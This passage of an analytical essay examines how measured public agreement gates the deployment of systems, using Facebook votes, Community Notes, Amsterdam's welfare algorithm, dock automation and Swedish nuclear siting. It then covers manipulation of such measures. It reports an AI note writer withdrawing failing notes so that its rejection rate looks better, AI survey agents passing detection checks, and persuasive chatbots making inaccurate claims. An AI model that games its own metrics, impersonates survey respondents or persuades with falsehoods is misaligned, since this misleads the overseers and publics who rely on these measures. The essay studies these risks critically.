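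Laws are now the main restraint on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium, a return to a fixed time limit like the one in the 2023 AI letter. Later that year two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were pursuing research on embryo editing. The main legal obstacle to their using it in American patients is a clause in the annual spending law that stops the drug regulator from considering such applications. Congress first added the clause in 2015, and it lapses unless Congress renews it, regardless of public opinion.

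## Cases where agreement decided whether a system went ahead

Biologists wanted "broad societal consensus" before anyone edited human embryos for pregnancy, but nobody ever measured it. In four of the five cases below, someone counted votes or ratings, and a rule set what would follow from the result. The fifth, Amsterdam, is a useful comparison because a council's objection there was not binding.

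| Case | Who was asked | Threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's policies, 2009–2012 | All users | 30% turnout | The company decided |
| Notes on posts on X | Volunteer raters | A score that requires support from raters who usually disagree | The public doesn't see the note |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A council of up to 15 people | None | The city decided |
| Automation at US ports | Union dockworkers | A majority of votes cast | No contract, and probably a strike |
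| Nuclear waste in Sweden | The municipal council | A majority | No repository there, unless the government overrides the council |

### Facebook's vote to end voting

In 2009 Facebook promised its users a vote on changes to its terms and its privacy policy. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. The first vote needed about 60 million participants to be binding. It drew a little over 600,000, most of whom supported the new terms. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that the company then promised to lower the 30% threshold, and that researchers had called the vote "democracy theatre".

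Three years later, the threshold was still 30%. In June 2012, 342,632 of Facebook's more than 900 million users voted, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Of those who voted, 87% wanted to keep the old policies, but Facebook adopted the new ones.

That November the company proposed more changes, including an end to the votes. The proposal received more than 20,000 comments, enough to trigger a vote under the existing rules (The Daily Dot, 2012). Facebook's *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported that 589,141 of 668,872 voters (88%) wanted to keep the old policies. A binding result needed about 300 million voters, roughly 450 times the actual turnout and more than twice the turnout in the US presidential election a month earlier. Facebook adopted the changes, and users never voted on its policies again.

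Facebook said it was ending the votes because the system "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality" (AFP, *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy*, 2012). This is a fair criticism of letting the number of comments trigger a vote, since a campaign can get thousands of people to paste the same sentence. But it doesn't justify ending the votes, because the company could have chosen a different trigger.

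A turnout quorum usually protects the status quo, as it did in Romania, but Facebook's favored the change the company had proposed. If turnout fell below 30%, the proposal went through, so opponents needed hundreds of millions of people to vote, while the company could win without persuading anyone. Schrage says Facebook promoted the vote by email and in news feeds. Even a sincere effort could hardly have reached 30%, which suggests the threshold was too high from the start.

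The 88% doesn't show what a billion users thought, because people who disliked the changes had more reason to vote. A random sample of 1,000 users would have been better evidence, at far lower cost. In response to comments and to regulators, Facebook did clarify how it would share data with affiliated companies.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

X, then called Twitter, began a fact-checking project named Birdwatch in January 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Each note appears publicly under the post only if it passes a test of agreement.

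Under the first rule, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group of like-minded raters could meet that threshold alone. On 28 February 2022, the company replaced it with a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

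- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is this rater's leniency.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- *i*ₙ is the note's score, the helpfulness that the other terms do not explain.

Nobody enters raters' political views. The software infers the positions from past ratings, by placing people who rate alike near each other. This method is called matrix factorisation, because it approximates a huge table of raters and notes with a few numbers for each. The software chooses all the numbers together to minimise this sum over all ratings *r*:

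Σ(*r* − predicted rating)² + 0.15(*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The first part measures the prediction errors, and the rest penalizes large values. Because the penalty on note scores is five times the penalty on positions, the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. A note passes if its score is at least 0.40 and fails if it is −0.08 or lower. Between those scores, it stays labeled "needs more ratings".

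For a simplified example, suppose *μ* is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of 0, and every rater's position is either +1 or −1. Three notes receive ten ratings each:

| Note | Ratings | Share helpful | Old rule (84%) | Score *i*ₙ | New rule (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine raters at +1 say helpful, one at −1 says unhelpful | 90% | passes | 0.20 | falls short |
| B | Four of five on each side say helpful | 80% | falls short | 0.49 | passes |
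| C | Ten raters at +1 say helpful, and nobody at −1 rates it | 100% | passes | 0.12 | falls short |

For note A, the predictions match the ratings if 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0. Adding the equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.2, so *f*ₙ = 0.5, and the penalty hardly changes either number. For note B, each side's average rating is 0.8, so the note's position is 0 and its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which the penalty lowers to 0.49.

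Note C shows what the penalty is for. The ratings establish only that *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ add up to about 0.7. The penalty makes *f*ₙ five times as large as *i*ₙ, so even unanimous support from one side is not enough. The real calculation is harder because the software also estimates the raters' positions and leniency at the same time.

After a first round of scoring, the software also removes raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings match the provisional verdicts, or if their own notes scored badly. These filters removed about half of the raters in the data that Wojcik and colleagues used. They exclude careless and malicious raters, but also sincere people who are often in the minority. If a benefits office similarly stopped surveying claimants whose earlier answers had been in the minority, measured support would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

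The model also uses a single scale, so if raters divide mainly by party, it can miss a disagreement between, say, doctors and patients. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second dimension but left it out because it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073.

There is reasonable evidence that the new rule selects better notes. In a survey experiment from December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this type of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%, no better than for the whole set of notes tested. A later survey with different notes found a 26% effect for the new model.

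The rule may also have changed how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the switch, which a banner had announced to raters. A measure of how cleanly raters split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Raters therefore disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the two camps less closely. Other changes on the platform could explain part of this.

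### Few notes, and late ones

Most Community Notes on X never receive a verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and mid-2024. Only 10% appeared under a post, and 30% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared, leaving about 7% of all the notes on display.

Publishing a note draws more support from raters who share the writer's viewpoint and more negative ratings from those with opposing views. Chuai and colleagues found that notes about health and politics were especially likely to disappear. Similarly, a system that meets an agreement condition before launch may fail it later, because many opponents start to pay attention only when the system is in use.

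More recent figures are similar. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, found that 8.9% of the notes people wrote between September 2025 and March 2026 appeared publicly, while 79.5% still needed more ratings. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health topics never left the "needs more ratings" category.

Successful notes often come late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 6.2 hours from writing to publication and a mean of 21.7 hours, because a few notes take days. For health posts, a median of 10.4 hours passes before someone writes the note. Bertani and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours from post to published note, although half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. If reposting keeps halving every six hours, 95% of the reposts have happened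 by hour 26.

One study found that reposts dropped by 46% after a note was published. Another found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete them. But when a note appears after 26 hours, only 5% of reposts are still to come, so a 46% drop prevents about 2% of the total. Corrected users also don't seem to write fewer misleading posts afterwards (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

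### AI writers that earn a larger quota

X announced in July 2025 that it would let AI systems write notes, and admitted the first one that September. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which both people and AI systems may write notes, but only people rate them. An AI writer's permissions depend on how people rated its earlier notes, which makes this the closest working example of a system that gains or loses freedom to act according to cross-group agreement.

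Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who run the programme, describe how an AI account earns its permissions:

1. **Test mode.** The account submits 50 notes that no one rates. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automated check for abuse. A model trained on past ratings also checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion.
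2. **Probation.** The account may submit up to ten notes a day until it has written 20.
3. **A quota based on ratings.** The limit then depends on the account's hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number rejected, divided by all recent notes that count.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Suppose raters find 36 of an account's last 200 notes helpful, reject 6 and leave 158 undecided. The hit rate is (36 − 6)/200 = 15%, so the account may submit 200 notes a day. If the next 200 include 22 helpful notes and 12 rejected ones, the rate falls to 5% and the quota to 15 a day. Cuts take effect without a manager's approval, and a run of rejections triggers them faster. If raters reject three of the last five notes that got a verdict, the limit drops to five a day. If they reject eight of the last ten, it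 drops to two.

A good record also gives an account access to more posts. New accounts see only the posts for which users have most clearly requested a note, about 430 a day. The largest feed, about 24,000 posts a day, is open only to accounts whose helpful notes outnumber their rejected ones by at least 100 over 90 days.

As an account's record improves, it can write more notes and has more choice of subject, but people must still agree on each note before the public sees it. The equivalent in the benefits office would be an AI that may draft more decisions, and on harder cases, as claimants' ratings improve, though every draft would still need sign-off.

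The standard for AI accounts is higher than the one human writers meet. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, raters find 10.4% helpful and reject 9.0%, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI account with that record would be limited to five notes a day. Of the 65 AI accounts that began the test mode, 32 later submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

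By then AI had become the main source of published notes. X's own team runs the largest AI writer under the same rules. It wrote 41% of all notes and 52% of published notes, while using 22% of the ratings. The daily number of published notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

Whether AI writes better notes than people depends on the comparison. Purnell found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared publicly up to March 2026, twice the human rate. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) field-tested a single AI writer and found that 13.1% of its notes were published, compared with 18.0% of human notes, though raters rejected only 1.1% of the AI's notes and 4.1% of the human ones. AI writers can reach posts sooner, but raters took about as long to judge their notes in Purnell's data, with a median time to a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. The most common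 complaint about unhelpful AI notes was that the post didn't need a note.

Raters' attention limits how many notes can be decided. X received 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but each note got 35% fewer ratings on average, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). The total number of ratings therefore hardly grew. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for publication. Too few people had rated these notes to show whether they could win agreement across viewpoints.

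X's own AI writer saves ratings by withdrawing notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A withdrawn note still counts towards the total in the hit rate, but not as a rejection. It therefore costs the writer less than losing would, and the rejection rate understates how often raters disliked its work. (Coordinated attacks on the ratings are a separate problem.)

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer format in which an AI drafts a note and raters may suggest changes. If they find the draft unhelpful, the AI revises it using their suggestions and they rate it again. This continues until the note's rating settles as helpful or two weeks have passed.

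### Amsterdam overrules an objection

In 2022, a participation council representing people who receive benefits advised Amsterdam to stop its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check. The city had to listen to the council's advice but didn't have to follow it.

The city had a serious case for going ahead with the model, which used 15 pieces of data about each application. The city reported in the Dutch algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, such as age and nationality. It also expected the model to be better than its staff at identifying applications worth investigating. Few other authorities had checked their models so carefully. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never tested whether its own model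 disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

But according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, even though the city had corrected the bias it found in testing. The city reached the milder conclusion that its bias analysis was inconclusive, and ended the project on that basis.

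People close to the project had read the same evidence very differently. The pilot manager, Paul de Koning, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team, the Pulitzer Center reports. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, had informally advised the city for almost two years. In *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025), he says he nearly fell off his chair in February 2023 when he learned that the city wanted an algorithm to assess every application.

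The participation council gave its warning before anyone had data from real use, and the city's tests had missed a problem serious enough to end the project. The pilot doesn't prove that the council was right about everything, since someone who thinks the city should not score benefit applicants at all would object even to a perfectly fair model. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), a later summary by the project's researchers, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" but doesn't mention that it advised the city to stop.

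### Dockworkers and automated cranes

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts had more power because they could stop work. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), negotiates with an employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). Their 2018 contract barred fully automated equipment and allowed semi-automated equipment only once both sides had agreed on staffing. When that contract ran out in autumn 2024, the union struck for three days. The two sides soon settled on pay but did not agree on automation until January 2025.

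The new contract still does not allow full automation. Employers may introduce more semi-automated machines, such as cranes that move containers on rails, but must create union jobs tied to them. FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike* reports that the deal covers about 25,000 workers at 14 ports. Union members ratified it in February with nearly 99% in favour, according to Fortune (2025).

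The dockworkers' 99% vote was on a package that combined terms on semi-automated cranes with a 62% pay rise over six years, which takes the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. Members could only accept or reject the whole package, and rejecting it risked another strike. The vote is good evidence that they preferred the package to the alternative, but it doesn't show that 99% of them approve of the cranes, and it is little evidence of what they would have accepted on automation alone, or for how much pay.

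The contract lasts until 30 September 2030, when automation comes up for negotiation again. Employers needed the dockworkers to come to work, so the dockworkers, unlike Facebook's users, could be heard without a special turnout rule. The benefits went to those with this bargaining power. Lorry drivers, importers and consumers also depend on the ports but had no vote.

On the West Coast, a different union had made a similar trade years earlier. According to the employers' association there, PMA (2019), the union accepted employers' right to automate container handling in 2008 in return for maintenance and repair work on the new equipment. In 2019 a local branch in Los Angeles tried to stop an automation project by appealing against its coastal permit. The employers called this an "end-run" around the contract. They had a point, since a company can hardly invest if agreements don't hold. But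 workers who joined after 2008 lost their jobs under an agreement they had no say in.

### A municipal veto on nuclear waste

Swedish municipalities have a formal veto over nuclear waste sites. The Environmental Code requires the government to ask the municipal council whether it accepts a repository before giving permission. The Code lets the government overrule a refusal if the facility is of the utmost national importance and no better site is available, but the government has never done this for a waste repository. Finland gives the host municipality a veto without such an exception.

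SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, first investigated two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, as possible sites. In local referendums in 1995 and 1997, a majority in each voted against further work, and SKB left both. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. In 2011 it applied to pack spent fuel into copper canisters at Oskarshamn and bury it about 500 metres underground at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

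Oskarshamn's council voted yes in June 2018. Östhammar's council followed on 13 October 2020, with 38 votes in favour, 7 against and 3 abstentions (Kearney, 2020, *Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov’t Go-Ahead*). In that year's local poll, 82% of respondents had supported the repository plan (*Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*), so the councillors' votes closely matched public opinion. The government approved the project on 27 January 2022, and a court later granted the environmental permit.

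Experts had disagreed about whether the repository was safe, and the municipality's approval did not settle the question. In January 2018 the radiation safety authority supported SKB's application. The Nuclear Heritage Network's *Final repository plans in Sweden failed* (2018) reports that the environmental court recommended against it, whereas World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository* describes both opinions as positive. The court had in fact wanted the government to withhold permission until there was more evidence that the copper canisters would last. SKB supplied further material, which the council saw before it voted.

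Local support also had material causes. *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, by MKG, an environmental group that scrutinises nuclear waste plans, points out that the area relies heavily on nuclear jobs, that SKB sponsors local sport and culture, and that the municipality would receive compensation if the government approved. The consent still has value, since people who live beside a nuclear plant know more about the industry than most, and payment for accepting a burden can be fair. But residents were deciding partly about their own livelihoods, and future generations will bear much of the remaining risk.

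In 2002 Nevada's governor vetoed a national nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, as federal law allowed, and Congress overrode him by simple majority a few months later. Nevada kept fighting the project in court and in Congress, the next administration stopped it, and the site still holds no waste. Sweden accepted refusals in the 1990s, which delayed its own repository by years, but it now has a permit and a willing host.

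### Unreachable thresholds and useful objections

Facebook and Community Notes both set thresholds that most proposals miss. Facebook got what it wanted when a vote fell short, whereas a note that falls short doesn't appear, so its writer has a reason to find wording that more people accept. An organisation that runs the count should therefore lose out when the threshold isn't met. If low turnout lets a benefits office keep its AI running, for example, the office has little reason to make the survey easy to find or answer.

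Before adopting a threshold, the office could test it on past surveys. Facebook knew that turnout in its 2009 vote was about a hundredth of what its rule required, but it kept the rule. A test would also show whether a proposal failed because it divided people or because few people responded. X puts notes that failed for either reason in the same category. A proposal with few responses might pass with more, whereas a divisive one usually needs changes.

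Objections helped most when someone had to act on them. After voters in Storuman and Malå rejected the repository in referendums, SKB turned to places that would accept it. Amsterdam also heard objections in 2022, but used them to adjust the model and learned that the adjustment was not enough only when it tried the model on real applicants. The city could have kept its right to proceed and still agreed with the council beforehand on what pilot result would end the project. These few cases can't show how often objectors are right, and published accounts probably over-represent the times they were. Still, writing down an objection and a test for it takes little effort compared with running a pilot that fails.

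## How the trigger can be manipulated

When deployment depends on measured agreement, people have a reason to manipulate the measurement. They can change the answers, who is counted, the question, or the opinions themselves. Deployers usually want a yes and opponents a no, and most of these methods work for both.

### Misreported answers

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that under any voting rule that chooses one winner from three or more options, either one person always gets her way or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order and that every option can win.

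Suppose nine claimants each name their favourite autonomy level, and a tie goes to the higher level. Four name the AI deciding alone, four name no AI, and the ninth names sign-off. The tie goes to the AI deciding alone, which the ninth claimant likes least. If she instead names her second choice, no AI, that option wins by five to four. Another rule might remove this opportunity to gain by misreporting, but by the theorem it would create a different one unless it made somebody a dictator.

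A yes/no vote with a fixed quota escapes the theorem because it has only two outcomes. A claimant who wants the system can never help it by voting no, and one who opposes it can never hurt it by voting yes. (This fails if the vote also needs a minimum turnout, since opponents may then do better by staying home.)

But the benefits office asks three yes/no questions, and its rule links them. Suppose the option of letting the AI decide alone has failed, and exactly 600 of 1,000 respondents accept sign-off, which needs 60%. One of the 600 likes suggesting best but prefers sign-off to no AI, so her honest answer on sign-off is yes. If she answers no instead, sign-off fails and the office drops to suggesting, which she prefers.

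The office could remove this incentive by asking each person for one favourite level. A level would pass if enough people named it or a higher one. Someone who favours suggesting would already count against sign-off, so she would gain nothing by naming no AI instead. In 1980 Hervé Moulin described a family of rules like this, which generalise the median. They remove the incentive to misreport if each person likes a level less the further it is from her favourite. The test would be stricter, though, because people who prefer suggesting but would accept sign-off would now count against it.

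Asking how strongly people feel makes the trigger open to manipulation again. Suppose a system needs an average score of 6 out of 10, and five claimants honestly give it 7, 7, 5, 5 and 4, for an average of 5.6. If the two supporters say 10 instead, the average rises to 6.8, and if the other three then answer 0, it falls to 4. Once everyone exaggerates like this, the rule works as a yes/no vote that needs 60% support, though anyone who goes back to answering honestly has less influence than the rest.

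People asked for exact thresholds may also exaggerate. In the earlier example, five claimants would tolerate wrongful refusal rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%. If the office used the average, 4.4%, the most lenient claimant could raise it to 8.4% by claiming to tolerate 30%. The median would stay at 4%. A claimant can move the median only by naming a number on the opposite side of it from her true threshold, which moves the median further from that threshold.

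This protection works best when a person's preferred answer to one question doesn't depend on the outcome of another. A claimant who would tolerate more wrongful refusals in return for a shorter wait has to guess the outcome of the waiting-time question before she can choose her best answer on refusals. The median also offers little protection against extra participants who give extreme answers. If two more people join the five and both name 10%, the median rises to 5%.

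People can also manipulate measures of disagreement by answering falsely. In an example from Colley and colleagues, four voters rank four issues, and one of them misreports her ranking to make issue *b* look more divisive. The score of *b* rises from 0.26 to 0.70, and it overtakes *a* as the most divisive issue. If a benefits office used such scores to decide which complaints to negotiate over first, her false ranking would move *b* to the top of the list.

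One ballot matters much less in a larger group. In simulations with 100 voters and eight issues, a simple method of adding fake rankings needed about 35 extra voters to make the least divisive issue the most divisive. Colley and colleagues note that a better method might need fewer. Groups whose real opinions were more alike were harder to manipulate.

Missing answers distorted the divisiveness ranking more easily. With more than ten issues, randomly deleting 10% to 20% of the comparisons between pairs of issues was enough to lower the correlation with the true ranking to below 0.5. A saboteur could exploit this, but respondents who lose interest halfway through a long questionnaire could have the same effect.

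### Holding out for payment

If a deployment requires unanimous consent, any party can demand payment for not blocking it. Suppose an AI system would save an office $1 million a year and needs the consent of 20 parties, each of which would lose $10,000. The office could pay each of them $30,000 and still keep $400,000. But if each holds out for $60,000, the demands total $1.2 million and the deal collapses, even though everyone could have gained from it.

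The office can't easily tell when parties are exaggerating their losses, because only the parties know what they would lose. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when losses are private in this way and everyone has a veto, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even for projects that are certainly worth their cost.

A person can hold out for a more favorable mix of options, with no money involved. In the three-party example of Choo and colleagues, person 3 accepts any mix that sends at least 12.5% of cases to option C. If she pretended to have a higher standard, she could push C's share up to about 23%, the most the other two would accept. But if she claimed to need 25%, no mix would satisfy everyone and she would get the fallback.

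A 75% threshold weakens such bluffs because the office can proceed without the agreement of any five of the 20 parties. But the office will leave out the five that ask for the most, and some of those may really have the most to lose.

### One actor posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many different people. AI has made this much easier in online surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI agent that fills in questionnaires under an invented identity. It remembers its earlier answers, takes as long to read as a person would, and makes typing errors that fit its supposed level of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Some questions tested for AI by asking for something few people could do, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the agent nearly always declined.

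Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents, depending on the poll, could have changed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people. He did not test this on a real poll.

When an agreement condition has a high threshold, fake responses can block deployment more easily than they can trigger it. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people requires 75% support. If true support is 73%, a deployer must add 80 fake yeses to reach the threshold. If true support is 77%, opponents need to add only 27 fake noes to bring measured support below the threshold. With a 50% threshold, overcoming a two-point gap takes about 40 fake responses in either direction.

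A rule that requires support from half of each group is even more vulnerable to manipulation. If a small group has 50 respondents and 27 say yes, adding five fake "no" responses to that group blocks the whole deployment.

Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one questionnaire is much easier than lasting in a managed panel, where the company checks devices and follows each account over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it, so they have an interest in the answer. But later evidence partly supports them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests to detect AI agents. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test,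 compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's MTurk, the lowest and highest rates among seven online platforms. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers.

The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen them. They never caught an agent whose designer knew them in full, but that agent cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would run it to make money from surveys. Someone trying to get an AI system approved has a different budget, and at that price the 80 fake yeses would cost about $500, plus the cost of obtaining accounts that the platform will invite.

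People also commit a lot of survey fraud without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

### Fake comments and coordinated ratings

The largest known case of fake public comments is from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. One college student submitted 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

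In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality board rejected rules meant to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The vote was 7–5, according to Canary Media's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, had generated the comments. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

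Using AI to write a comment isn't fraud if the person named agrees with it. California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* alleges that the campaign used residents' names without their consent, but says nobody knows how many. It is also unclear whether the comments changed the vote.

Software can also multiply a real person's objections. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review.

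A comment count can sometimes be inflated without anyone writing more comments. Until September 2026, the US government's comment website let people state how many others their submission represented, and added that number to the public total without checking it. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000.

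*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that US law limits the damage from fake comments by requiring agencies to consider the arguments in comments but not their number. People still fake comments to influence the press and politicians. An agreement condition would make the number itself decisive, which would give people more reason to fake it.

Because Community Notes requires support from raters who usually disagree, one side can hardly get a note published alone, but it can more easily block one. In the earlier example, two extra "unhelpful" ratings from one side would lower note B's score from 0.49 to about 0.38, just under the 0.40 needed for publication. In simulations published in 2025, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues found that 5% to 20% of raters acting in bad faith could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing. Manipulation may be harder in practice,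 because X removes raters whose early ratings often differ from the final verdict.

### Choosing the question, the date and the groups

Whoever writes the question can win approval for a proposal that few people would have chosen. Suppose the median claimant wants a benefits office's AI to use five types of personal data, and judges any other number by how far it is from five. If the only alternative is no AI, which uses none, the office can propose nine types and win, because nine is closer to five than zero is. It would lose if the ballot also offered a version with four types. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this power of an official who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and showed that the official can get more when the alternative is worse. A benefits office that lets the queue for human decisions grow therefore improves its AI's chances of approval,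 even if it doesn't intend to.

Opponents can do the reverse by comparing the AI with a better alternative that no one will fund, such as a decision by an experienced official within a week. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whoever sets the order of votes can make any of the three options win by saving it for a final vote against the one it beats.

The design of a questionnaire can also influence the people who answer it. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* reviews research on websites that ask voters about issues and match them with a party. A meta-analysis of 22 studies with more than 70,000 users found that these sites significantly affected how people voted, and other studies found that the questionnaire's design made a difference.

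Whoever chooses the survey date can time it to favor their side, such as just after a good quarter for a deployer or just after a scandal for opponents. Deployers can also benefit from repeating the survey, even without any such event. If true support is 73% and the threshold is 75%, a random survey of 1,000 people still has about an 8% chance of passing. An office that may try ten times has a better than even chance of passing at least once, and after that it has no reason to ask again. The six-month wait in the benefits-office rule would spread ten attempts over about five years. Pooling the new answers with the previous round's would be a stronger safeguard, provided the system hadn't changed in between.

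When at least half of each group must support deployment, a deployer can choose groups that spread the opponents evenly, as the division by age did in the earlier example. Opponents can instead look for a division that concentrates them in one group. If 300 of 1,000 claimants say no, a characteristic that puts 130 of the 300 in the same group of 250 is enough to lower that group's support to 48%. Such a characteristic is easier to find when there are more ways to divide people.

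The list of people to survey deserves as much attention. If the office asked only people who currently receive benefits, it would leave out everyone the AI had wrongly rejected. Those people are likely to oppose the AI, so excluding them means that a higher error rate might even raise its measured support. Surveying everyone who applied, as the benefits-office rule does, avoids this.

### Persuasion by conversational AI

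Someone can also change the measured level of agreement by changing what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

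| Measure | Average across conditions | Estimate for the most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change in agreement, people who had disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of those claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

In the experiment with a one-month follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Giving people many facts and figures worked better, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Training for persuasion raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, so this ability isn't confined to large companies.

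In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured the share of people who support a policy, which is closer to an agreement condition. In their first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition fees by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. The advert lasted a minute at most, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time. A second experiment, that November, used newer models that always argued against the participant's view. Their average effects ranged from about 12 to 19 points. The researchers measured these effects immediately after the conversation.

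Effects on choice of candidate seem smaller. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, though effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Opinions about a benefits office's software are probably easier to change than loyalty to a candidate, since most people have thought much less about the software.

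Studies differ on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. They caution that their participants were paid, and that people may not choose to spend long debating politics with an AI in ordinary life.

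### A system that talks to its judges

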